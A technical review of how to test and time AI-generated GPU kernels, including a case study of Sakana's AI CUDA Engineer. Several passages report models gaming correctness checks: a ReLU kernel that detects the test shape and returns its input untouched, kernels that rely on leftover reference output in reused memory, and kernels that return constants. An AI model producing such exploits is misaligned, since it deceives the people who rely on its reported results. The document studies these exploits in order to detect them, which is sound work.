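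*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) found more failures in a larger audit of 2,638 kernels, taken from the sessions that Dr. Kernel's models had learned to imitate. The source system had accepted and timed all of them, but 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance. Most of these failures came from inputs containing NaN or infinity, for which the kernel returned an ordinary number and PyTorch did not. Without the tests on those inputs, the failure rate falls to 8.7%.

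CUDA's usual maximum function returns 0 for max(0, NaN), whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. A generated ReLU that uses the CUDA function can therefore hide the first sign that training has gone wrong. But a kernel that receives only finite numbers does not need to preserve NaNs. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged that 16 were plainly broken, 8 passed or failed depending on the tolerance, and 7 were outside the scope of the check.

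KernelBenchX tests each of its 176 tasks on normal inputs and again on inputs that include rare values 50 times larger. Five systems made 30 attempts at quantisation tasks, which involve storing numbers as small integers with a scale factor. None succeeded, although many of the kernels compiled, so compiling is weak evidence of correctness. The systems used older models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, so little can be inferred about current ones from these failures.

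### A practical order of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, so that most wrong kernels fail within seconds.

1. Test the harness itself with a known good kernel and one that returns zeros. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, a known good kernel exposed four of ten measurement errors. Another of the ten gave the reference and the generated version different random weights, which made correct convolutions look 140% wrong.
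2. Run the kernel on random inputs at the intended shape. Compare the result with an FP64 reference, using a tolerance that depends on the size of the output.
3. Repeat the same call several times. Then change the inputs and weights in place and call the kernel again.
4. Change the values: negative numbers, very small numbers, rare large ones and an added offset of 10,000. Include NaN and infinity if the kernel must handle them as the reference does.
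5. Change the shapes, layouts and number formats, and combine them. *KernelGenBench* (2026) builds its tests this way, because some errors appear only in a particular combination.
6. For a training kernel, check every gradient.
7. Run the memory and race checkers on a small input, since they slow a kernel down considerably, and run the delayed-stream test.
8. Run the whole model with the new kernel, and compare its final outputs or its training loss with the original's.

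A search can reserve some tests for its best candidates. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) requires all candidates to pass the official test on every workload, but tests only each run's new best kernel on unfamiliar shapes and extreme values. Large gains also trigger a memory check.

A kernel that passes all eight can still be wrong on an input that nobody tried, and a race may appear only when another program changes the timing. The result also applies only to the hardware and software used in testing. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a kernel that reads beyond its shared memory but gives correct results on today's GPUs, with no guarantee that it will do so on future ones. Ruling out errors on all inputs requires a formal proof, and kernels written to exploit the test can be detected only with checks designed for that purpose.

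## Measuring speed against a fair baseline

Once a kernel passes its correctness tests, the harness times both the kernel and the baseline, then divides the baseline's time by the kernel's to get the speedup. Careless timing can distort either measurement, and a slow baseline can make an ordinary kernel look impressive.

### What the timer covers

The CPU launches a kernel without waiting for it to finish. A script that reads the clock just before and after the call therefore measures only the launch, which takes microseconds even if the kernel runs for a second. *How to Accurately Time CUDA Kernels in Pytorch* (Atkins and MacLeod, 2023) describes two remedies. The script can synchronise, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock again. Alternatively, it can place a CUDA event before the kernel and another after it. Events are timestamps that the GPU records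 when it reaches them in its queue of work. Synchronised timing includes the Python call and the launch, so it measures how long a caller waits. Events leave out most of that overhead, so they are better for comparing kernels.

The result also depends on which work is timed. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, a guide from a machine learning compiler project, times a multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices followed by a ReLU on a B200. Events around both steps gave a median of 105.2 microseconds over 20 samples. A profiler measured 87.0 microseconds for the multiplication alone and 11.7 for the ReLU. Dividing the multiplication's 137 billion operations by 87.0 microseconds gives 1,580 trillion operations per second, and dividing by 105.2 gives 1,307 trillion. Both figures are legitimate, but using one for the new kernel and the other for the baseline would show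 a 1.2× difference even if the two were equally fast. Memory allocation, format conversion and weight preparation must likewise be timed for both kernels or for neither.

### Warm-up, caches and clocks

The first few calls are slow for reasons unrelated to the kernel. PyTorch may still be compiling code, trying out convolution algorithms or requesting memory. The chip also takes time to reach a steady temperature and power draw. On the B200, MLC found that times were still falling after 50 warm-up calls and had stabilised by 500. KernelBench's three warm-up runs absorb most of the one-off delays but may end before the chip reaches a steady state.

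After warm-up, repeated calls on the same data can be unrealistically fast because the data stay in the L2 cache. With a batch of one, the kernel for the first section's example layer reads 8.4 megabytes of weights, which takes 2.5 microseconds from an H100's main memory. In a benchmark loop, the weights stay in the 50-megabyte L2 cache, so the kernel can read them faster than that. In a real model, data from the other layers would replace them between calls. A harness can overwrite the cache before each call, outside the timed interval. Sul and Ré (2026), in *ThunderKittens 2.0*, found that explicit flushing makes the measured times noticeably longer, so they rotate through several copies of the inputs that together are about three times the size of the cache. PyTorch's `empty_cache` function only releases unused memory and does not clear the L2 cache.

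The GPU also lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit, and it can do so when idle. Agarwal and colleagues retracted a real speedup because their timing loop paused between trials, which let the clock drop. Atkins and MacLeod recommend fixing the clock well below its maximum. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't rule out throttling, and it measures the chip at a lower speed than most users run it. MLC advises alternating between the implementations, so that neither always runs on a hotter device.

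Even the values in the test matrices can affect measured speed. For weeks, Sul and Ré got speeds 100 to 150 trillion operations per second below those that NVIDIA's CUTLASS profiler reported for its own kernels. By default, the profiler was rounding its test inputs to whole numbers. Such inputs flip fewer bits in the chip's circuits, which lowers the power draw and makes throttling less likely. In their experience, choices like this can change a result by up to 10%. A claimed speedup of 1.05× is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is faster unless the same harness timed both kernels on identical inputs.

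Their procedure is a sensible default. It runs 500 warm-up launches, then times 100 back-to-back launches between a single pair of events. Every kernel gets the same random inputs, with a short rest before the next kernel. Dividing the interval by 100 gives the average time per launch but not the spread, so the whole measurement should be repeated several times. MLC's 20 samples ranged from 103.1 to 131.2 microseconds, a spread wide enough that two identical kernels could appear to differ in speed by 1.27× if the best run of one were compared with the worst run of the other.

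Developers summarise repeated runs in different ways. MLC uses the median, which a few slow runs barely affect. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU physics simulations, takes the minimum of five calls, each in a fresh process. The minimum filters out interruptions but describes the best case. The benchmarking tool in Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* adds a 95% confidence interval. In its sample output, one kernel is 2.48× faster than the reference, and the interval for its running time is 1.10 to 1.26 milliseconds. If the reference time is exact, the speedup is between about 2.3× and 2.7×.

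### Very short tasks

Every kernel launch adds a fixed overhead, which can be most of the measured time for a very short kernel. Suppose a launch takes 10 microseconds, after which the baseline runs for 4 microseconds and the new kernel for 2. The new kernel runs twice as fast, but the measured speedup is (10 + 4) ÷ (10 + 2), or 1.17×. With a thousand times as much data, the measured speedup would be 1.995×.

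Launch overhead can also inflate a speedup. Suppose each kernel launch adds 10 microseconds. A baseline that launches three kernels, each doing 1 microsecond of work, takes 33 microseconds. A single kernel that does the same work takes 13 microseconds, a 2.5× speedup that comes entirely from saving two launches.

Dozens of KernelBench's original Level 1 and Level 2 tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged them in version 0.1, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task. The ReLU task went from 13 microseconds to 6.97 milliseconds, a sum over one dimension from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds, and a square matrix multiplication from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds. If 10 of the ReLU task's original 13 microseconds were overhead, even an infinitely fast kernel would have achieved only a 1.3× speedup. The same overhead would be about 0.14% of the new ReLU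 task's running time.

Larger tasks make it easier to judge the code, but the results are less informative about programs whose kernels are short, as many are when a language model generates one token at a time. For these, a harness can use a CUDA graph, which records a series of launches and replays them together with little overhead per kernel. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes a harness that does this and averages 100 samples. If it cannot record a graph, it falls back to ordinary event timing and notes this in the results. The note is worth checking, because if only one of the two kernels being compared was timed with a graph, the speedup would mostly reflect launch overhead. Without a graph, the CPU's speed also affects the result, and NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications* lists changes in CPU frequency among the causes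 of unstable timings.

Launching fewer kernels is a real improvement if the program launches them one at a time, but most of the saving disappears if the program already replays them as a graph.

### Checking a time against the hardware's limits

The speed-of-light bound from the first section catches many timing errors in a minute of arithmetic. The Stanford lab works through the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices on an H100:

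- Arithmetic: 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations. At about 990 trillion per second, this takes 0.138 milliseconds.
- Data movement: reading two matrices and writing one moves 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or 96 megabytes (counting a megabyte as 1,024² bytes). At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

The longer time is the bound, so no kernel can do this multiplication in less than 0.138 milliseconds. A reading of 0.10 milliseconds means the timer missed some of the work, the kernel skipped some of it, or the kernel used a faster number format. In FP8 the bound would be 0.069 milliseconds. Real kernels take noticeably longer than the bound. MLC's took 87 microseconds on the B200, where the bound is 61 microseconds. A reading almost equal to the bound is therefore also suspicious, and some benchmarks now flag such readings automatically.

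The same calculation limits the possible speedup. If PyTorch takes 0.20 milliseconds for this multiplication, no BF16 kernel can be more than 1.45× faster. The benchmark SOL-ExecBench builds its score on this idea. With t for the kernel's time, b for the baseline's and L for the bound, the score is

(b − L) ÷ ((b − L) + (t − L))

The baseline scores 0.5, and a kernel that reaches the bound scores 1. If the baseline takes 0.20 milliseconds, the kernel takes 0.16 and the bound is 0.14, the score is 0.75. The speedup is only 1.25×, but the kernel has closed two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the bound. On the benchmark's 26 kernels from language-model serving, *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports a score of 0.815 on a B200. A single kernel with that score would have closed 77% of the gap.

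The bound holds only for the computation it assumes. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task from the Muon optimiser, which repeatedly multiplies a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix by polynomials of a smaller square one. The PyTorch version needs ten products involving the large matrix. An equivalent method needs only four because it first combines several steps on the square matrices. Some generated kernels ran faster than the bound that Li and colleagues had derived from the PyTorch code. This gave scores above 1 and even below 0, so they dropped the score. A time below the bound is a reason to read the code, which occasionally contains a better algorithm.

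### Choosing a baseline

The weakest common baseline is PyTorch in eager mode with full FP32 arithmetic. On an H100, the 4,096 × 4,096 multiplication takes at least 2.05 milliseconds in FP32 on the ordinary cores and at least 0.28 milliseconds in TF32 on the tensor cores. A generated kernel that takes 0.5 milliseconds by using TF32 is therefore at least 4.1× as fast as FP32 PyTorch. If PyTorch with TF32 takes 0.35 milliseconds, the same kernel is only 0.7× as fast as PyTorch. PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplications by default, but one line of code turns it on.

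The fair baseline depends on the precision the user needs. A user who can accept TF32 should compare the kernel with TF32 PyTorch, because changing one line to enable TF32 is far easier than adopting a new kernel. A user who needs full FP32 should compare it with FP32 PyTorch and reject any kernel that lowers the precision.

For a chain of operations, torch.compile is usually harder to beat than eager mode because it fuses the operations automatically. Agarwal and colleagues found that it cut the time for one embedding lookup from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds, so a kernel twice as fast as eager mode would still take about twice as long as the compiled version. Dr. Kernel's much lower scores against torch.compile are consistent with this. But torch.compile fails on some programs and is not always faster than eager mode. Agarwal and colleagues therefore time several baselines and use the fastest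 for each task, which takes little extra work.

Vendor libraries are part of the eager baseline, since PyTorch calls cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. Calling them directly can be faster, because they also offer fused versions and alternative algorithms that PyTorch may not choose. MLC recommends recording the library's version and selected algorithm, and putting the same tuning effort into the library call as into the generated kernel. A kernel tuned for one shape over 40 attempts has an advantage over a library call with default settings.

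The most demanding baseline is the best expert kernel for the same chip. It is the relevant one for attention and other heavily optimised operations, because nobody who cares about their speed runs the plain PyTorch version. It is also the hardest to choose, because the fastest kernel may be new or unpublished. For example, the Blackwell attention kernel of Oliaro and colleagues was much faster than FlashAttention-4 but only slightly faster than the fastest alternative available.

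### Averages, best-of-n and failed tasks

Most papers combine speedups with a geometric mean:

(s₁ × s₂ × … × s_N)^(1/N)

The geometric mean of a 4× and a 0.25× result is 1×, or no overall change, whereas their ordinary average of 2.1× would suggest a large gain. The geometric mean can also be converted from one baseline to another. If a set of kernels averages 3× over PyTorch by this measure and torch.compile averages 2× over PyTorch on the same tasks, the kernels average 1.5× over torch.compile.

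The geometric mean of the speedups doesn't measure how much time a user will save. If one kernel slows from 10 to 20 milliseconds and another speeds up from 0.1 to 0.025 milliseconds, the speedups are 0.5× and 4×, and their geometric mean is 1.41×. But a program that runs each kernel once takes almost twice as long as before.

Many papers report the best of n attempts. This is reasonable as long as they state n, since a user can also generate several kernels and keep the fastest. But the fastest measurement is partly luck. If five kernels are equally fast and each measurement has a random error of 3%, the best of the five will look about 3.5% faster than it is, and the best of 40 about 6.5% faster. Timing the winner again with fresh measurements removes this bias. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, three claimed speedups disappeared.

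Failed tasks cause larger distortions. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks, each with a speedup of 1.5×. The geometric mean is 1.5× if it covers only correct kernels, and 1.22× if failures count as 1× because the user falls back on PyTorch. Li and colleagues count each failure as 0.5×, which would give 0.87×. Counting failures as 1× comes closest to what a user would experience, though a sensible user would also fall back on PyTorch whenever the generated kernel was correct but slower.

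When average speedup excludes failed kernels, a stricter correctness test can raise it. When KernelBench-Verified lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The kernels were the same, but the stricter test had mostly removed those for large sums and normalisations, which tended to be slow.

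### KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, published this re-examination of KernelBench in July 2026. They asked seven models for five kernels per task, with no feedback between attempts, and kept the fastest correct one. The kernels ran on an H200, and the baseline was eager PyTorch with TF32 turned on. To count as correct, a kernel had to match the reference within 0.001 on the original test inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. The input shapes stayed the same because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast.

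The table gives geometric means over correct kernels. The last column comes from a separate experiment in BF16.

| Model | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Speedup, all tasks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88× | 0.90× | 0.85× | 0.92× | 1.63× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80× | 0.84× | 0.73× | 0.86× | 1.24× |
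| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61× | 0.58× | 0.57× | 0.77× | 1.08× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60× | 0.53× | 0.62× | 0.63× | 0.98× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57× | 0.46× | 0.60× | 0.80× | 0.81× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48× | 0.28× | 0.65× | 0.76× | 1.19× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47× | 0.32× | 0.62× | 0.59× | 1.10× |

GPT-5.5 scored 1.43× under the standard protocol, but the TF32 baseline and hidden inputs reduced this to 0.88×. On Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions dominate, the TF32 baseline lowered the score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs lowered it further to 0.85×. On Level 1, the hidden inputs lowered the score from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, the baseline accounts for about 95% of the drop on Level 2 and 62% on Level 1.

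The two corrections mostly affect different tasks. On 21.2% of tasks, only the corrected baseline made a difference, by at least halving the speedup of one or more of the seven models. On another 11.6%, only the hidden inputs did, by exposing at least one wrong kernel. Both corrections affected a further 2.4%.

The most extreme kernel caught with the hidden inputs was GPT-5.5's ReLU, which scored a 374× speedup. The test inputs for this task lie between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves such values unchanged. The generated code checks whether the input has the shape used in the test, 4,096 × 393,216, and if so returns it untouched. For any other shape, it runs a proper ReLU kernel. Testing with other shapes would not have exposed the trick, but negating the inputs did. The speed-of-light bound would have exposed it too. Reading and writing a tensor of this size moves 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at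 least 2.7 milliseconds on an H200, so a real speedup of 374× would require PyTorch to take at least a second.

GPT-5.5 also identified three Level 2 tasks that always produce zeros and returned zeros for them, with speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Those answers are correct, but Zhang and colleagues excluded the tasks because they would have raised the model's Level 2 average from 0.85× to about 0.98×.

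Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues judged two to be legitimate and four to be exploits. One of the four computes an average loss over a billion random entries but pairs many of them with the wrong target. The errors average out, so the kernel passes and records a speedup of 8.3×. Another, more debatable case stops calculating a running product once it reaches zero. This is correct for all finite inputs, but the 4.3× speedup depends on test data that bring the product to zero quickly. When the models tried these four tasks again without seeing the test inputs, the shortcuts did not reappear.

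### Memory use

A fast kernel is useless if the program runs out of memory, so Zhang and colleagues also recorded each kernel's peak GPU memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch. The model saved memory on 82% of Level 1 tasks, 64% of Level 2 tasks and only 36% of Level 3 tasks, where its kernels used about 14% more memory on average. The other models saved memory on 61–83% of Level 1 tasks and 20–30% of Level 3 tasks.

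Kernels that saved memory on memory-bound work often saved time too. For GELU, an activation function that the reference code builds from seven small operations, GPT-5.5 wrote a single fused kernel that ran 8.5× as fast and used 48% of the memory. The gain is real, but torch.compile also fuses such chains and would probably have achieved much of it. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, stored transposed copies of a network's weights to avoid transposing them later, which cuBLAS already handles efficiently. Its version used 1.81× the memory and ran at 0.26× the speed.

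### Does 0.88× understate the models?

In BF16, PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, so changing the settings gives neither side an advantage. GPT-5.5's kernels ran at 0.90× the baseline speed on Level 1, 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3. The average, weighted by the number of correct kernels, is about 1.18×. GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks in BF16, for example 84.5% of Level 2 instead of 99%, so this average leaves out more failures.

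Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance between arithmetic and data movement. Matrix multiplication is twice as fast in BF16 as in TF32, so the operations around it take a larger share of the time and fusing them saves relatively more. This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't fit their main example, a matrix multiplication followed by four smaller operations. GPT-5.5's version scored 0.21× against the TF32 baseline and 1.70× in BF16. They estimate that PyTorch takes 0.8 milliseconds for the TF32 multiplication and 0.15 for the rest. On those figures, a score of 0.21× means the generated version took about 4.5 milliseconds, and poor fusion of the small operations can hardly account for the extra 3.6.

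A more likely explanation is that the generated code called the matrix library in full FP32, while the baseline used TF32. The protocol seems to change the setting only for the baseline, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline puts kernels that call cuBLAS at a disadvantage. If this happened often, 0.88× understates the generated kernels' speed, just as 1.43× overstated it. The BF16 results are the fairest of the three comparisons because both sides use the same format.

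The experiment also gave the models no feedback, which CUDA Agent and the search systems rely on heavily, and it used models available in May 2026. Comparing against eager mode favours the models, since torch.compile would have been a harder baseline on many Level 2 and Level 3 tasks.

### Results with newer models

In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 56 Level 1 tasks in BF16 on an A100, measuring speed against the fastest of three baselines for each task. The model wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the tasks. On 22 of the 56 tasks (39%), its kernel was verifiably faster than the baseline, with a median speedup of 1.235× and a maximum of 3.06×. The median covers only those 22 kernels, so it is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 0.88×.

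They also estimated how much running time such kernels would save in whole models. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers users, 86% of its GPU time goes to library matrix multiplications and FlashAttention, which they assume nobody will improve. Only 8.9% goes to operations that the generated kernels could replace. At the measured success rate and median speedup, replacing them would save about 0.7% of the running time. (The paper's table gives 1.32%, apparently calculated from the higher gains in a separate test on recommendation kernels.) For a recommendation model, where 58.2% of the time is open to improvement, the estimated saving is 8.6%.

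There now appears to be more room to improve matrix multiplication and attention than was assumed. In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave five models 26 tasks taken from expert code for attention, mixture-of-experts layers and similar operations. Each model had 350 turns to write, test and profile Triton kernels on a B200. The published scores use an unusual baseline, the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for each task. Because the scores are geometric means, dividing one by another converts them to other baselines. The table shows the converted scores for the three models that solved every task.

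| Kernels | Against PyTorch | Against Fable 5's first correct kernel | Against the expert kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48× | 2.68× | 1.15× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25× | 1.38× | 0.59× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23× | 1.31× | 0.56× |
| Expert | 42× | 2.33× | 1× |

GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 48 times faster than one baseline and 15% faster than the experts' kernels, and an announcement could truthfully report either figure. The 15% is far more informative and also more impressive, since the other two models reached less than 60% of the experts' speed. When the models also received written explanations of the experts' designs, without the code, GPT-6 Astra's kernels became 1.43× as fast as the experts' and Opus 4.8's nearly matched the experts' speed.

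Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead may come from the benchmark's set-up. The model could tune its kernel to the three or so configurations per task and submit the best of many timed versions, while the experts wrote for general use. The benchmark also contains only tasks on which an expert had found a large improvement over plain PyTorch, so the 48× figure is weak evidence about ordinary operations.

Even a strong baseline can go out of date within months. *CAKE* appeared in August 2026. By November, *ForgeKernel* had compared its kernels with seven published ones from *CAKE* and two other systems. Its kernels matched or beat all seven, by an average of 39.4%.

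## The AI CUDA Engineer: speedups claimed and corrected in 2025

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, built the evolutionary search described earlier after a public failure. It had reported speedups for the first version, the AI CUDA Engineer, that its own harness had measured wrongly. Sakana published the kernels along with the claims, which made the error easy to find and left a good record of it.

### The announcement

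Sakana AI launched the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes Sakana as claiming speedups "as high as 10—100x faster than native and compiled kernels in PyTorch". Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that Sakana also claimed speedups of up to 5× over existing CUDA kernels.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covered all 250 KernelBench tasks. For each task, four language models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) wrote 40 kernels in ten rounds of four. Model fees came to about $15 per finished kernel. The two largest speedups on the project's web page are 381× for instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of each image, and 147× for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above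 the diagonal.

Six days before the launch, METR had reported far smaller gains on a filtered version of the same benchmark. The best single model it tested, o3-mini-high, reached an average speedup of 1.81×, and choosing the best model for each task raised the average to 2.01×.

### Refuted within about a day

Sakana had released more than 17,000 kernels that its harness had marked as correct, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. Users on X did so almost immediately. They found that one kernel, probably the one for lower triangular matrices, was about three times slower than PyTorch, although Sakana had listed it with a speedup of about 150×.

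TechCrunch cited an unnamed user for the 3× slowdown in an article that Kowatek reposted as *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. The article also quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who wrote that Sakana's code was subtly wrong and that getting "wildly different results" from two benchmark runs should have made the company stop and think. Sakana credits another user, @main_horse, with testing the kernels and finding that the system had bypassed the correctness check.

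The article describes the claim as being about training models, but the AI CUDA Engineer wrote only forward passes, and training also needs backward passes.

### How a kernel could pass without doing the work

Sakana described the flaw as a memory exploit in its evaluation code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists the same kind of exploit among those it has often seen on KernelBench. It typically works like this:

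1. The harness runs the reference implementation, which writes the correct output to a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness saves a copy of the output for the comparison and releases the block. PyTorch keeps released memory for reuse and does not erase it.
3. The generated code requests memory for its own output, without asking for any starting values. The output has the same size as the reference output, so PyTorch is likely to hand over the block it has just got back. The correct answer is still in it.
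4. The kernel writes nothing, or fills in only part of the output.
5. The harness compares the block with the saved copy and finds that they match.

The exploit needs two copies of the answer, one for the comparison and one in memory that can be given to the kernel. This can easily happen, for example if the harness runs the reference twice or moves the reference's output to the CPU.

A kernel that does no work takes little longer than a launch, so its speedup can be enormous. An ordinary bug can also inflate the speedup. If an indexing mistake makes a kernel compute only a tenth of the output, the leftover answer fills in the rest, and the kernel looks both correct and fast.

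The models did not need to know about the flaw for this to happen, although Sakana said that its system had "cheated". They only had to write one broken kernel of the right kind, and the search then selected it for its speed. Kyo Takano similarly thought that the leftover result slipped through by accident and that the flaw could be detected only afterwards. Takano's post appears on *AI CUDA Engineer*, a Japanese wiki page of reactions on Scrapbox.

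The first half of that view is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with Halfacree's original article, written before the correction. Halfacree reported that Sakana had already thrown out some early results after discovering that the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. The company therefore knew about this type of error before the launch and had not fully removed it.

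The search could also spread a bad kernel. Its prompts included earlier kernels, sometimes from other tasks, so a broken kernel with a 100× speedup would have appeared as the best example for the models to follow.

### The apology and the revised report

Sakana responded on 21 February in a statement that Scrapbox reproduces in full. The company acknowledged the memory exploit "in a number of cases" and said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised to its readers, promised a revised paper, and said it had made the correctness checks and timing code more robust, but did not specify the changes.

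The company's chief executive, David Ha, later told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results suggested an improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1× to 2×, in line with METR's results.

The revised report by Lange and colleagues gives a median speedup of 1.34× over eager mode across all 250 tasks. On 186 tasks the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median of 1.52×. Some of the original records disappeared, while others hardly changed:

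| Task | Original claim | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | 381× | 4.13× |
| Product of two lower triangular matrices | 147× | 0.44× to 4.41×, depending on the search settings |
| Diagonal matrix times an ordinary matrix | about 57× | 56.8× |

In the revised report, the first working kernel for multiplying lower triangular matrices has a speedup of 0.36×, meaning it takes 2.8 times as long as PyTorch. This is close to the slowdown users on X had found. The later figure of 4.41× is believable because multiplying two lower triangular matrices needs only a sixth of the arithmetic of the full multiplication that the reference does.

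The revision played down the flaw somewhat by replacing the statement's "a number of cases" with "a small percentage of cases". The new wording may be accurate as a share of all kernels, but the affected kernels were likely to be among the fastest, which were the focus of the announcement.

In November 2025, Sakana's web page for its kernel archive still advertised the uncorrected 381× and 147× speedups, next to the median of 1.34×. The address of the original announcement now shows the abstract of a September 2025 paper by Lange and colleagues.

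### The benchmark's weak tasks

The diagonal-matrix speedup remained after the revision because it came from KernelBench's inefficient reference code, not from leftover memory. Fixing the harness could not remove speedups of this kind.

The revised report still highlights several such results. One Level 2 task applies a three-dimensional convolution, then group normalisation, and then averages the result. Group normalisation subtracts each group's mean from its values, so with freshly initialised weights the final average is zero for any input. A kernel can therefore skip the convolution and return a constant. Sakana's first working kernel for this task had a 112× speedup before any attempt to optimise it.

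METR had removed tasks like this from its own study. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they kept them because they wanted a simple comparison with the published KernelBench results. They checked their best kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code, but six of the eight Level 1 and Level 2 kernels that the revised report highlights in its tables are for tasks that Sakana itself later classed as contaminated.

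That classification appeared in the September paper. Lange and colleagues ran their new search system on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13×. Excluding the contaminated tasks lowered the average to 1.49×.

The paper shows two of the kernels behind the higher figure, 3.13×. One handles the diagonal matrix and runs 51 times as fast as eager mode. The other runs 124 times as fast, on a task that ends by averaging over channels and applying softmax to the single value that remains. Softmax of a single value is always 1. The generated code contains a complete convolution but writes a constant instead of using the result, so the compiler can delete the convolution. A reviewer who skimmed the code could easily think the kernel computed it. If 3.13× is an ordinary mean over all 200 tasks, these two kernels alone contribute 0.87 of the 3.13.

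Sakana's filter probably removed some honest gains along with the false ones, so the drop to 1.49× doesn't measure exploitation alone. The filter excluded 88 of the 200 tasks, a far larger share than METR excluded. Some failed numerical tests adapted from METR's, for example because the output hardly varied with the input. But about 60 of the 88 were excluded only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference code to be inefficient or redundant. One of these tasks multiplies matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU, like the example layer in the first section, and a good kernel should fuse those operations.

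The figures show how much weak tasks can inflate an average even when the harness works. They do not measure the effect of the memory flaw, because the September experiment used a newer system and harness.

### robust-kbench

The September paper also introduced a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench. It has fewer tasks than KernelBench, and they come from recognisable workloads: layers of a small network for classifying handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), a block of the image network ResNet-18, and parts of the language model Llama. Most of the MNIST tasks include both a forward and a backward pass.

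Each task has several sets of initial weights and several input configurations, so a kernel that works only for particular weights or a particular shape should fail. The harness measures running time in more than one way and collects reports from PyTorch's profiler, NVIDIA's profiler and a tool that analyses the source code without running it. Lange and colleagues required outputs to match the reference within 0.00001, a thousand times stricter than KernelBench's original tolerance. A kernel that switched to FP16 or TF32 would usually fail this test, so the speedups probably do not come from lower precision.

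The 2.5× forward speedup given earlier is the highest among a dozen tasks, so a typical kernel gained less. Some of the MNIST operations are so small that part of their gain may come from launching fewer kernels. The paper's main comparison is with eager mode, which is the easier baseline to beat.

Lange and colleagues suggest that backward passes improved less because models have probably seen few backward kernels in their training data, and because a fused backward kernel may have to recompute intermediate values that the forward pass did not store.

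The ResNet kernel kept its advantage on new input shapes, but two simpler kernels did not. Passing correctness tests on several shapes therefore did not ensure that a kernel was fast on all of them. Each kernel cost about $5, a third of the February figure.

Compared with the original announcement, 2.5× is a modest result. It is also much better evidence.

### An outside audit of the archive

The kernels from February 2025 are still public. According to the revised report, the archive holds 30,615 kernels, of which the harness marked 17,481 as correct and 8,690 as faster than eager mode. People use such archives to train models and as baselines for new systems, so it matters how many of the kernels are genuine.

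Hari and colleagues examined part of the archive in March 2026, when they needed a comparison for µCUTLASS. For each of their 59 KernelBench tasks, they took the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked as correct and had a language model review the code. If the model found that the kernel exploited the test or only called PyTorch's own operations, they moved on to the next fastest, until the model accepted a kernel or none were left.

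After 450 reviews, 52 tasks had an accepted kernel, though 24 of those kernels had minor flaws. Two other tasks had no correct kernel in the archive. The reviewer rejected every candidate for the remaining five tasks, which Hari and colleagues attribute to PyTorch-only code in three cases and exploits in two.

The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13×. If a user used PyTorch for the remaining seven tasks, the mean across all tasks would be 1.11×.

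Nearly 400 rejections out of 450 do not mean that most of the archive is worthless. The review started with the fastest kernels, where exploits are most likely. The five failed tasks may also account for many of the rejections, since the reviewer had to go through every candidate for those tasks. Code that only calls PyTorch can also be correct and useful, although it is not evidence that a model can write kernels.

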